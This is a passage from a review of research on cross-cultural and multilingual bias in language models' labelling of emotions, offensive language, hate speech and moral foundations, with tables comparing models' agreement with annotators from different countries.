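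In the single-language models, the distances between emotion words in Japanese barely correlated with those in English (0.055), but in the multilingual model the correlation was 0.485. Spanish and Chinese also moved closer to English, and the English words kept much more of their original arrangement than words in the other languages did. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that training on many languages together pulls the other languages' emotion words towards English.

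This is suggestive, but the single-language models had learned from different texts, which would lower the correlations between them even if emotions were the same across languages. The 271 words were also machine-translated from an English list, so a Japanese emotion with no English name could not appear. A more direct test of pride and shame was inconclusive. XLM-RoBERTa represented English "pride" as slightly more positive than the Japanese equivalent and English "shame" as slightly more negative, as the psychology predicts, but it did not represent English "pride" as more intense.

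They also asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When they asked in English and told the model that it lived in Japan, it said it would be nervous but determined. When they asked in Japanese, it called the confrontation fun and exciting, which their annotators judged culturally inappropriate. *CULEMO* (2025), a later benchmark, criticises their tests of pride and shame for using only 19 questions about two countries. The models are long obsolete, so the study now matters mainly for the questions it raised.

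Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a far larger test, CEDAR, described in *Tears or Cheers?* and made up entirely of situations that people in different cultures interpret differently. White lanterns, for instance, suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive elsewhere. To find such situations, the researchers had three LLMs guess the emotion in seven languages and kept the scenarios for which the guesses differed between languages. They then discarded the guesses and had at least five native speakers of each language choose from 14 emotions. Each language has the same 1,166 scenarios in text and another 400 with pictures.

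None of the 17 models tested reached an average of 50% on the text scenarios, though random guessing would score only about 7%. The table shows the percentage of these scenarios on which three well-known models matched the native speakers' majority.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 46.5 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
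| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 44.6 | 46.6 | 47.5 | 50.4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 | 33.6 | 49.7 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 29.6 |

All three models did better in Swahili than in Japanese, although far more Japanese text is available for training, so weak language skill is a poor explanation for the difference. The errors in Japanese also tended to go in one direction. Across the models, embarrassment and sadness were chosen about 20 percentage points less often than by Japanese annotators. Careless annotation would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

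CEDAR can't show how often this matters in practice, because the researchers filtered about 42,000 candidate scenarios to keep the ones most likely to divide cultures. A model would presumably do better on ordinary posts. GPT-4.5, rather than people from each culture, wrote the scenarios in English and translated them into the other six languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Two of the models in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also helped to select the scenarios, which could have raised or lowered their scores.

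The best evidence on newer models comes from pictures. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected the emotions that native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic saw in 6,792 artworks. The majority answers of all three groups agreed for only 13.6% of the works. All 16 models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched the English speakers best. GPT-5.5 matched the English speakers on 58.6% of the artworks, the Chinese speakers on 41.8% and the Arabic speakers on 32.0%. The skew evidently persists in more capable models, at least for art.

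### Norms for showing emotion

People also differ in which feelings they think are proper to express. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with an earlier survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, which asked how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Some of the emotions were "engaging", meaning that they tie people to one another, such as friendliness and guilt. Others were "disengaging", meaning that they assert the individual, such as pride and anger. Latin Americans said they would express the engaging emotions more strongly than the disengaging ones, and European Americans said the reverse.

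GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B were asked the same questions and told to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile. In all six models' answers, both Latin Americans and European Americans favoured engaging emotions. This was correct for Latin Americans but wrong for European Americans, even though European Americans probably supplied far more of the training data.

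This result does not fit the simple idea that models understand Americans and misjudge everyone else. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that it may be related to training that rewards models for being warm and agreeable. A model trained to be friendly may also portray the people it imitates as friendly. When the models had to choose directly between an engaging and a disengaging emotion, only Gemini switched to the human pattern for European Americans, and only by a narrow margin.

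The models' answers were also too uniform. The team asked each question 190 times and calculated how many points of the six-point scale the answers effectively used. Human answers used about five points, and the models' answers used about three. Raising the randomness setting did not make most models' answers more varied, nor did it reliably make them more accurate.

These results don't directly measure how well a model labels a text, because the models had to predict what a person would express, not identify what a writer had expressed. But the two tasks are connected, since a reader who expects Americans to keep their pride to themselves may overestimate how proud an American must be to write a boastful post. No one has yet tested whether models make this mistake.

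### Where the writer comes from

Turdubaeva and Lee used reports from a 1990s survey in which students around the world described occasions when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. The reference label is the emotion the writer reported, so annotators could not introduce errors by misjudging it. They took 350 reports from each of 15 countries, all in English translation, and gave them to six models from 2024. Each model answered 15 times for every report, once as a person from each country.

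The assigned nationality made little difference. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged from 0.72 when it answered as a Finn or a Malawian to 0.75 for several nationalities, including American. Accuracy varied much more with the writer's country, from 0.62 for Chinese reports to 0.80 for Austrian and Malawian ones. When GPT-4o answered as a Chinese person, its accuracy on the Chinese reports rose only to 0.67. The same instruction did not improve Mistral 7B's accuracy.

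GPT-4o was more accurate on reports from Malawi, Honduras and India than on those from Sweden, New Zealand and the United States, so the countries do not divide neatly into Western and non-Western. But Chinese reports were the hardest for all six models, and some of the errors look cultural. One student felt anger when South Korea won more gold medals than China, but GPT-4o predicted joy whichever nationality its persona was given. Another felt shame at failing an exam through laziness, but with most of the non-Chinese personas the prediction was guilt.

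The models generally had difficulty identifying shame and guilt. GPT-4o found 81% of the guilt reports but only 55% of the shame reports, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 47% of the guilt reports and 79% of the shame reports. The two models distinguished these emotions quite differently, so a researcher counting shame in a set of diaries would get different results from each. Joy was easy to identify, with an F1 of at least 0.92 for every model.

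Some of these results are hard to interpret because the researchers asked the model what emotion "you" would feel in the situation, but scored its answer against what the writer had felt. If a model responding as an Austrian answers "guilt" for the failed exam, it may be right about Austrians even if the writer felt something else. This problem affects the comparison between writers' countries less, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Chinese reports was low even when it answered as a Chinese person. Some of that difference could still come from how much detail the students gave or how well their words were translated three decades ago.

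### Instructions in English or in the local language

Muhammad and colleagues found that English prompts usually worked better than prompts in the language of the text, although the latter might seem more likely to help a model follow the text and reflect its speakers' norms. The advantage of English was clearest in low-resource languages, including Hausa and Emakhuwa, and it was largest for Dolly and Llama 3.3. An exception was Algerian Arabic, where Qwen2.5-72B did better with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic.

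Studies of culture also mostly find that models do better when prompted in English than in the culture's own language. On CEDAR's Japanese picture scenarios, Gemma 3 27B was right 44.1% of the time with English instructions, 39.3% with Arabic ones and only 30.5% with Japanese ones. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B matched Chinese speakers' labels for artworks 49.6% of the time when they asked in English and 38.7% when they asked in Chinese, though for Arabic speakers' labels, asking in English or Arabic made no difference. In the survey of social emotions, all six models came closer to the human pattern when Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked about Mexicans and Chileans in English instead of Spanish.

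The most likely explanation is that models have been trained on far more instructions in English. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that English training text may also contain more about Latin American culture than Spanish text does. Dai and colleagues hypothesize instead that prompts in the local language bring out stereotypes. The Latin American study translated the emotion words along with the prompts, so the models may have been answering slightly different questions about "pride" and "guilt" in each language.

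The language of the instructions may be starting to matter less in the strongest models. Piccolo and colleagues found that writing the instructions in the language of the text changed the results of GPT-6 Luna and the two best decision models by less than 0.01, which is consistent with the Indonesian check on GPT-4 Turbo. They tested only European languages, so someone working in Hausa or Emakhuwa should still check whether the instruction language makes a difference.

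### Weak language skill, a foreign norm or noisy labels

A model may score low on emotion detection in a language because it processes the language poorly, because it links the text to different emotions than speakers do, or because the labels are unreliable. The main cause varies by language.

*BRIGHTER* happens to include a test of how language skill affects scores. Its Emakhuwa texts are translations of its Mozambican Portuguese texts, and the two sets have identical reliability figures, so the labels were apparently carried over too. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.404 in Portuguese but only 0.204 in Emakhuwa. Weak language skill, perhaps along with imperfect translation, almost certainly explains the drop, because foreign norms and noisy labels would affect both versions equally. It does not explain why the Portuguese score was also low.

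To isolate the effect of a foreign norm, researchers need to keep the content and language of the prompt the same and change only the community that supplies the labels. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B, using English for all the instructions. The model matched English speakers on 57.6% of the artworks, Chinese speakers on 49.6% and Arabic speakers on 37.9%. Errors in processing foreign text can't explain the gap, because the prompts contained none. Noisy labels are not a good explanation either, because the majority emotion won about 70% of the votes among both English and Arabic speakers. The emotional norms the model learned are apparently closest to those of English speakers. Part of the gap may have another cause, since even after fine-tuning the model was somewhat less accurate on the Arabic labels (61.6%) than on the English ones (67.2%).

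Noise is the least well measured of the three. Muhammad and colleagues randomly split each text's annotators into two groups, and the groups' answers matched more than 60% of the time in every language. That figure is not on the same scale as F1, so we can't use it to estimate how high a perfect reader of Yoruba would score. Scoring each annotator against the others, in the same way as a model, would be a better check. The published individual labels make this possible, but with only three annotators for Yoruba the result would be rough.

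The models of 2024 probably had trouble mainly with understanding the low-resource African languages, which makes any difference in norms hard to detect. For Japanese and Chinese, which current models read well, a mismatch in norms is the more plausible explanation. None of these studies ran the full test that would settle the question. It would use posts by native speakers, present each one in the original and in a good English translation, and have people from at least two communities label both versions, with shame, guilt and pride among the options.

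## Offence and hate speech in different languages and communities

Whether a post is offensive depends on who reads it. The same post can offend one reader and amuse another without either being wrong about the writer, so the label "offensive" is incomplete without a specified audience. The label "sad", by contrast, refers to a fact about the writer, who was either sad or pretending to be, even if nobody else can check.

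### Offensive to whom?

An old friend who receives the message "You jammy bastard, you got the job!" will read it as congratulations, but a colleague reading over the friend's shoulder may wince if they grew up in a house where nobody swore.

Whether a reclaimed slur offends depends as much on who says it as on who hears it. A gay man can greet his friends with a word that would sound like a threat from a stranger, yet one of those friends may still hate the word because he remembers people shouting it at him. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), written by members of communities that have reclaimed the slurs in question, concludes that automated moderation does not capture such differences of attitude. A model often has only the text, from which it must infer who is speaking, and the clues in the text may also differ between languages. In *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues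 (2026) trained models to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, and found that the best threshold for calling a use "reclaimed" varied significantly by language.

Whether a religious insult offends also depends on the audience. "God is a fairy tale for grown-ups" would go unnoticed on an atheist forum, but posted under a funeral notice it could deeply hurt a religious family. They would be offended on behalf of something sacred, even though the writer never mentioned them. The post would not count as hate speech under the United Nations' working definition, because it attacks a religious belief rather than a group of people.

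Whether a text is offensive depends on its audience, even though some texts, such as a death threat with a racial slur in it, offend almost everyone. Defining "offensive" as "contains profanity" doesn't remove this dependence, because people still have to decide which words are profane, and they learn that from those around them.

People are not always right to take offence. For example, someone may be offended by a photo of two men getting married. An annotator's label can record that reaction, but whether the reaction is justified is a separate moral question.

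In principle, hate speech depends less on the audience than offence does. It is defined by an attack on a group, so a racist joke is still hate speech even if everyone in the room laughs. In practice, readers may need local knowledge to recognise the attack.

### The same comments in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) treat offence as a moral judgement about where acceptable language ends. They had about 4,300 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the published dataset of these ratings. It has 4,554 comments, each rated by at least three people in each of eight world regions.

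Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and culturally related countries), both at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. China's average was below 0.6, but Davani and colleagues warn that this could partly reflect who took part there, since more than two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50.

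The study also gave half of the raters a definition of extremely offensive language, which covered profanity and rude or hurtful words meant to insult someone. Regional differences were smaller among raters who had the definition, but still significant.

Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Two Brazilians can therefore easily disagree by more than the average Brazilian and the average New Zealander do. A model that perfectly predicted how offensive Brazilians find comments on average would still be poor at predicting any particular Brazilian's ratings.

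Averages can hide sharp disagreements over particular comments, though. One commenter asked whether God's law changes just because most Americans support abortion and same-sex marriage, the latter of which the commenter classed as adultery. Most raters found this offensive in the Arab countries, the Indian region, Latin America and North America, but not in Oceania, the Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa or Western Europe. Liberal and conservative readers might both have objected, for opposite reasons. With as few as three raters per region, two people can form a majority, so a single comment is weak evidence about a region. Across the dataset, regions disagreed most over comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation.

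All the raters also completed a moral foundations questionnaire. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. The team concludes that these two concerns help explain why regions differ. But they explain only a little of the difference, because the gap between the highest and lowest regions was 0.39 points, and a country's average score for care or purity had no reliable effect on its ratings.

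The comments were in English, and the researchers accepted only raters who said they were fluent. Oddly, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Some raters in the regions with lower rates may have missed references in the comments they rated.

### Hate speech across borders

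*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a collection of 1,580 English posts. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post as hate or not hate, and each country's label was the one most of its five annotators chose. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Among pairs of countries, Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

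Some disagreements probably came from differences in knowledge more than in tolerance. Annotators from four countries labelled a racist joke about Harlem as hateful, but the South Africans did not, perhaps because they didn't know Harlem as a Black neighbourhood of New York. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common cause of disagreement, followed by annotators' own opinions on divisive topics, and then by swear words, which can be harsh in one country and mild in another.

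To compare countries with different languages, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin for *Multi3Hate*. At least five native speakers in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the memes in their own language, using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. On average, the labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes, but those from the United States and India matched on only 67%.

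One meme's caption was about arriving in Cologne just in time for New Year, and only the German annotators labelled it as hate speech. Readers elsewhere may have seen a joke about a party, but many of the Germans would have remembered New Year's Eve 2015, when reports of mass sexual assaults in Cologne set off a dispute over refugees.

The countries agreed most about religion, with an average of 78%. The annotators' definition of hate speech did not include mocking a belief, so this result doesn't contradict the argument about religious insult. The countries agreed least about LGBTQ+ memes (61%), and the United States and China agreed on just 42% of these, below the 50% expected if both had labelled them by coin toss. The LGBTQ+ category had only one of the dataset's fifteen topics, so the 42% may be based on about 20 memes.

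Two groups of five people will sometimes disagree even if culture has no effect, so both teams also measured agreement between random groups of annotators drawn from all the countries. These groups agreed 81% of the time on the English posts, against an average of 78.8% between countries, and 79% of the time on the memes, against 74%. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore also occur between random groups. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of culture, because the random groups were culturally mixed. Culture made a larger difference for distant pairs such as the United States and India, which agreed 12 percentage points less often than random groups did.

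### Whose judgements the models matched

Both teams also asked models to label the material zero-shot. The table shows how often OpenAI's models agreed with each country's majority.

| Labels from | GPT-4, English posts | GPT-4o, English memes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6% | 75.8% |
| Britain | 79.7% | not tested |
| Australia | 78.0% | not tested |
| South Africa | 78.0% | not tested |
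| Singapore | 74.7% | not tested |
| Germany | not tested | 72.2% |
| Mexico | not tested | 69.2% |
| China | not tested | 68.7% |
| India | not tested | 63.1% |

GPT-4 matched American annotators' labels best and Singaporean annotators' labels worst. Singaporean annotators agreed with one another less than annotators elsewhere, which would make their labels harder to match, so Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all five annotators from a country agreed. The gap widened slightly, with GPT-4 scoring 95.3% for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore. GPT-3.5 did not show this skew. *CALM* (2026) reports that it scored 82.6% against American labels and 85.1% against Singaporean ones on the unanimous posts.

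The meme study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL 72B, LLaVA OneVision 73B and InternVL2 76B, each in five languages and with two forms of input. In 42 of these 50 tests, the model matched American labels best. Indian labels were the worst match in 30 tests and Chinese labels in 19. The language of the instructions made little difference. Even Qwen2-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched American labels best when both the meme and the instructions were in Chinese. Naming a country in the prompt didn't help in either study.

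It seems likely that GPT-4o judged these memes more as Germans and Mexicans do than as Indians do. A model that was reluctant to call anything hateful would tend to match the American annotators, who labelled the fewest memes as hate speech (51%). But that reluctance would not explain why GPT-4o matched the Germans much better than the Indians, since the two groups labelled nearly the same share as hateful (59% and 60%). Noisy labels are not a sufficient explanation either, because Mexican annotators agreed with one another slightly less than Indian annotators did, yet GPT-4o matched the Mexicans better. The memes all came from one mostly English website, so the result might be different for memes that Indians made for one another.

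Skew can favour people outside the United States. Davani and colleagues checked Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores comments for toxicity. Its scores correlated most strongly with ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, and most weakly with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. They suggest this could be because many of the crowdworkers who label training data live in the Global South. The tool also gives fairly high scores, which would bring it closer to raters who take offence more readily.

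Accuracy can vary by age as well as nationality. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 could estimate people's offensiveness ratings and found that its estimates were least accurate for people aged 50 and over. This is one of the few results from a recent model. The models in the CREHate and meme studies date from 2024 or earlier. Their successors may have a different skew, but GPT-5.5's results on artworks give some reason to expect the skew to persist.

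### Training in one language and testing in another

Many languages have few labelled examples of hate speech, so developers would like to train a model on a language that has plenty and use it on the others. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested this by fine-tuning the small model Llama 3 8B separately on each of 14 languages. They tested every version on all 14, which gave 196 pairs of training and test languages. They measured macro-F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

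Models usually did best in the language they were trained on, with scores from 75 in Korean and Chinese to 96 in English. The English-trained model scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. The Chinese-trained model scored only 38 on Arabic. Half of the Arabic test tweets were hateful, so a model that labelled every tweet harmless would have scored 33.

Some models scored exactly as high on another language as the model trained on that language. The Urdu-trained model scored 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali, the Indonesian-trained model scored 78 on Malay, and the Arabic-trained model scored 80 on Persian. The amount of training data may partly explain the Malay and Persian results. The Persian training set had about 1,000 hateful tweets, compared with about 4,500 in the Arabic one.

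The researchers next tried training a single model on everything, first with each language's full training set and then with 2,000 examples per language. Finally, they trained a model on each of five clusters of languages that had transferred well to one another:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

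| Test language | Trained on itself | All 14, full sets | All 14, equal shares | Its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| German | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Turkish | 90 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Arabic | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
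| Indonesian | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Korean | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Chinese | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Average | 85.0 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Pooling all the training data raised scores by 5 points for Spanish, 4 for German and 2 for English, but lowered them by 16 points each for Persian and Malay. The average score fell by 3.4 points. Testing only on European languages would have shown an improvement.

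Giving every language an equal share of the training data helped less than one might expect. Persian still lost 13 points and Malay 15, although the paper's text describes small gains for most low-resource languages. The equal-shares model had trained on nearly all the Persian data used for the Persian-only model, so the data from other languages, rather than a lack of Persian examples, must have caused the Persian loss.

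Training within clusters more than made up for the losses. Persian rose to 83 and Malay to 80, and the average was 2.9 points higher than for models trained on a single language. (The paper's text gives a gain of 5.62, which doesn't match its table.) Bokaei and colleagues found the same pattern in two other small models, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 4 4B, which gained an average of 2.4 and 2.1 points.

These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the clusters using scores from the same test sets. As a check, they left each language out of its cluster's training data and still got almost the same improvement. Some of these results are surprisingly good. The Arabic-trained model scored 70 on Urdu, while one trained on Arabic, Persian and Indonesian scored 90 without any Urdu. The check also has lower baselines for Hindi and Bengali than the main table, so it needs repeating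 before anyone relies on it.

### Why some languages help each other

Bokaei and colleagues measured three possible explanations for transfer between languages. Similarity in grammar and ancestry had the strongest correlation with transfer (0.46), followed by overlap in the years when the data were collected (0.35). The difference in dataset size was only weakly correlated (−0.19). Even a correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. For instance, Indonesian and Persian belong to different language families, yet the Indonesian-trained model scored 79 on Persian.

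The researchers propose that shared culture accounts for some of the rest. In the examples they read, they noticed that Indonesian and Malay writers use similar proverbs and animal insults, and that training on Arabic helped a model recognise religious and political hate in Persian. The Spanish-trained model caught crude insults against Chinese feminists but missed a sexist allusion to a Tang emperor whose reputation was ruined by his consort's family. The Korean-trained model did much better on posts of this kind. Models seem able to detect explicit abuse after training on almost any other language, but veiled abuse only when speakers of the two languages share the references. The cultural explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis. They did not measure culture, and they selected the examples by hand.

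Shared labelling habits are another possible explanation. The English, French, Spanish and German data all come from one earlier collection, and the English and French data share the same stated definition of hate. The Urdu dataset's definition also covers profanity and vulgar insults. Some reference labels are also doubtful. The paper's examples of hate that only transfer could detect include a Malay complaint about drivers who crowd motorcyclists and a sarcastic Hindi post about leaders who would rather build temples and mosques than help people. Neither clearly attacks a group for its identity, so a model that labels them as hate may simply have learned the annotators' habits.

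GPT-4o, tested zero-shot, averaged 65 across the 14 languages, with 82 in English and 45 in Urdu. The lower Urdu score may be partly due to the Urdu dataset's unusually broad definition and partly to its tweets being in Roman script. The study did not test any of the large models of 2026.

### How much hate is there in Singapore?

Singapore is a good place to compare languages because residents discuss the same events in several of them. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, analysed comments from 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube in English, Chinese and Malay. About 1.76 million of the comments mentioned one of eleven groups, such as Muslims, migrant workers or mainland Chinese.

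To choose a model for labelling, Ferrara compared eight open models' labels with human labels on 211 comments picked because they were hard to judge. The best was Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, with a kappa of 0.42. The others scored between 0.17 and 0.36. The 0.42 measures how well Phi-4 agreed with the human labels, though Ferrara sometimes describes it as a limit on agreement across models.

Phi-4 agreed with the human labels far better on a more representative sample of 89 comments, with a kappa of 0.91 and an accuracy of 95%. This is consistent with its result on the 211 comments, which were harder to judge than most. Agreement was perfect in English, 0.89 in Chinese and 0.65 in Malay, though each language made up only a small part of the sample.

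Estimates of the amount of hate depend heavily on how models label the hard cases. The precision and recall that Ferrara reports for the 211 comments imply that, for every 100 comments that people had labelled hateful, Gemma 2 9B flagged about 195 and Mistral Small 24B about 36. A newspaper using Gemma could therefore report more than five times as much hate among these comments as one using Mistral. Ferrara concludes that the absolute amount of hate is not well defined when models do the labelling, and relies on comparisons between groups and languages instead.

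Newer models have the same problem. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 to look for hostility to immigrants in 25,974 German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of the comments and Qwen3.5 flagged 30.6%. The wording of the task mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% when asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed these groups negatively, but 30.2% when asked for a single overall judgement.

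Human annotators found the task hard too. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was between 0.57 and 0.59 on whether a comment was about immigrants, but only between 0.43 and 0.49 on whether it was hostile, which again depends on the audience. Anyone who quotes a rate of hate speech on a platform should therefore say which model, instructions and annotators produced it.

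### The morals of hateful comments

Ferrara used Phi-4 to label the moral foundations of 3,323 comments that two differently worded prompts had confirmed as hateful. Purity was the most common foundation in all three languages, appearing in 55% of the hateful comments in English, 59% in Chinese and 75% in Malay. Loyalty and authority came next, while fairness never exceeded 23%. By these labels, people who post hateful comments in Singapore mostly accuse others of being degraded or disloyal, and less often of being unfair.

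The languages differed more in whom hateful comments targeted than in the moral foundations they involved. Comments in English most often targeted Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Those in Chinese focused on mainland Chinese and Chinese Singaporeans, and those in Malay on religion and LGBTQ people. Ferrara measured the differences with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association with language to 1 for a perfect association, and found 0.25 for targets and 0.08 for moral foundations. Ferrara infers that hate has local targets but uses moral language that is largely shared.

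That inference is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because Phi-4 labelled the Chinese and Malay comments from English machine translations. Translation may have removed local moral language, and a single model working only in English could easily impose its own pattern on all three groups. Ferrara repeated the analysis with a second model, Qwen2.5, but used the same translations. The kappa between the hate labels and judgements of the original texts was 0.56.

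A word list gave only partial support for the ranking of foundations in English:

| Foundation | Phi-4 | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 55% | 24% |
| Loyalty | 51% | 22% |
| Authority | 27% | 16% |
| Fairness | 23% | 15% |
| Care | 16% | 23% |

Purity ranked first with both Phi-4 and the word list, but care was only one point behind on the word list and last with Phi-4. Word lists ignore context, so the disagreement may come from the list. In a human check of 30 comments, Phi-4's moral labels were fully right for 80% and at least partly right for 97%. That is encouraging, but 30 comments are too few to compare three languages. The Malay figure of 75% is the least certain because it comes from only 403 comments, and Malay is the language where Phi-4 agreed least with the human labels on which comments were hateful.

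## Moral foundations in texts that are not in English

Ferrara labelled hateful comments in English, Chinese and Malay with the same five moral foundations, which makes sense only if these mean roughly the same thing in all three languages. According to Moral Foundations Theory, they should, but psychologists have disputed this for years. The dispute matters for detection because a model could sort texts into the theory's categories perfectly and still miss a concern that the writers care about deeply, if none of the categories covers it.

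### Do people everywhere have the same foundations?

The theory holds that the foundations are universal and come from human evolution. Psychologists usually test whether they are universal with a questionnaire. If care is a single concern, people who agree strongly with one statement about care should tend to agree with the others, and the same should hold for fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The answers should therefore form five clusters, known as factors, in every country.

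The key study behind the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire drew on a narrow group of people. Of its participants, 80% were from the United States, 87% were white, all spoke English and most were highly educated (Iurino and Saucier, 2018, *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*). Iurino and Saucier analysed a short version of the questionnaire in 27 countries on five continents and had difficulty finding any five-factor model that worked across them.

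*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* found more support for the theory using the short version in 30 societies, where the answers supported five separate concerns. But the questions' "loadings", meaning how strongly each question reflects its factor, differed between WEIRD and other societies. For example, a question about chastity might measure purity well in one country and poorly in another. Researchers could then find five factors in both countries but couldn't safely compare their average purity scores. The poor fit that Iurino and Saucier found doesn't refute the theory, since the problem may lie in the questions.

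*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) responded to such criticism with a new questionnaire and split fairness into equality and proportionality. According to *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), Mohammad Atari's main goal was to get beyond the morality of WEIRD societies. The split separates texts that the old list grouped together. "Everyone in the office should get the same bonus" and "The people who worked hardest should get the biggest bonus" both counted as fairness, although the two writers disagree.

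Most research on detection still uses the original five foundations, including all the tests in English, Chinese and Polish described below. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* merged equality and proportionality back into fairness, although the Reddit comments it used had separate labels for them.

### Moral word lists in Japanese and Chinese

Word lists were the first tools for detecting moral foundations in languages other than English. *Beyond English: Evaluating Automated Measurement of Moral Foundations* (Cheng and Hale, 2026) mentions lists in Turkish, Japanese, Portuguese and Chinese. Most began as translations of an English list, and they clearly show how a category can change in translation.

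Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, started with 324 English entries and produced 741 Japanese ones. The verb *mamoru* was hard to classify because it can mean "protect", "defend" or "obey". Three native speakers decided that its core meaning was protection, so the dictionary lists it under care. When a Japanese writer says that children should obey (*mamoru*) the rules, a program using the dictionary therefore counts the verb as a sign of concern for care rather than authority.

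To test the list, the researchers asked 386 Japanese people to describe situations that followed or violated each foundation. The list's care words were the most frequent in the descriptions of care, and the same was true for the other foundations. This is encouraging, but the participants had just read explanations of the foundations and may have borrowed their wording. Those who scored higher on care or fairness in the questionnaire also used slightly more of the list's words for that foundation, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11. The relationship was not significant for loyalty, authority or purity. Matsuo and colleagues suggest that these three may depend more on culture and that the questionnaire may measure them inaccurately in Japan. However, the correlations for care and fairness are so small that their contrast with the other three is weak evidence.

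A word list translated from English also misses any moral concern that the English list lacks. *C-MFD 2.0* (2023), a Chinese moral dictionary, addresses this by adding specifically Chinese moral words from a large general dictionary, and it identifies several candidate foundations beyond the five classic ones. In *Construction of a Chinese Moral Dictionary for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Computing*, Wang, Liu and Yu (2020) considered the classification schemes of English moral dictionaries inadequate and designed their own labels for 25,012 Chinese words.

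A group of related words doesn't prove that people have a separate moral foundation, so the Chinese candidates are still unconfirmed. But they indicate what a detector with five categories would miss, as it would miss honour in the invented post about the daughter.

### Two opposite verdicts in English

Even in English, researchers haven't settled how well LLMs detect moral foundations. Two 2025 papers by Maciej Skórski and Alina Landowska reached opposite conclusions. *The Moral Gap*, from July, concluded that LLMs systematically under-detect moral content, while *Beyond Human Judgment*, from August, concluded that LLMs typically rank among the best 25% of human annotators and miss far less moral content than people do.

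Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 and other models, and both used the Reddit comments of Trager and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of true cases that Claude missed according to each paper, and the August paper's estimate for the average annotator.

| Foundation | Claude Sonnet 4, July | Claude Sonnet 4, August | Average annotator, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 42.4% |
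| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 40.9% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 52.4% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 56.5% |
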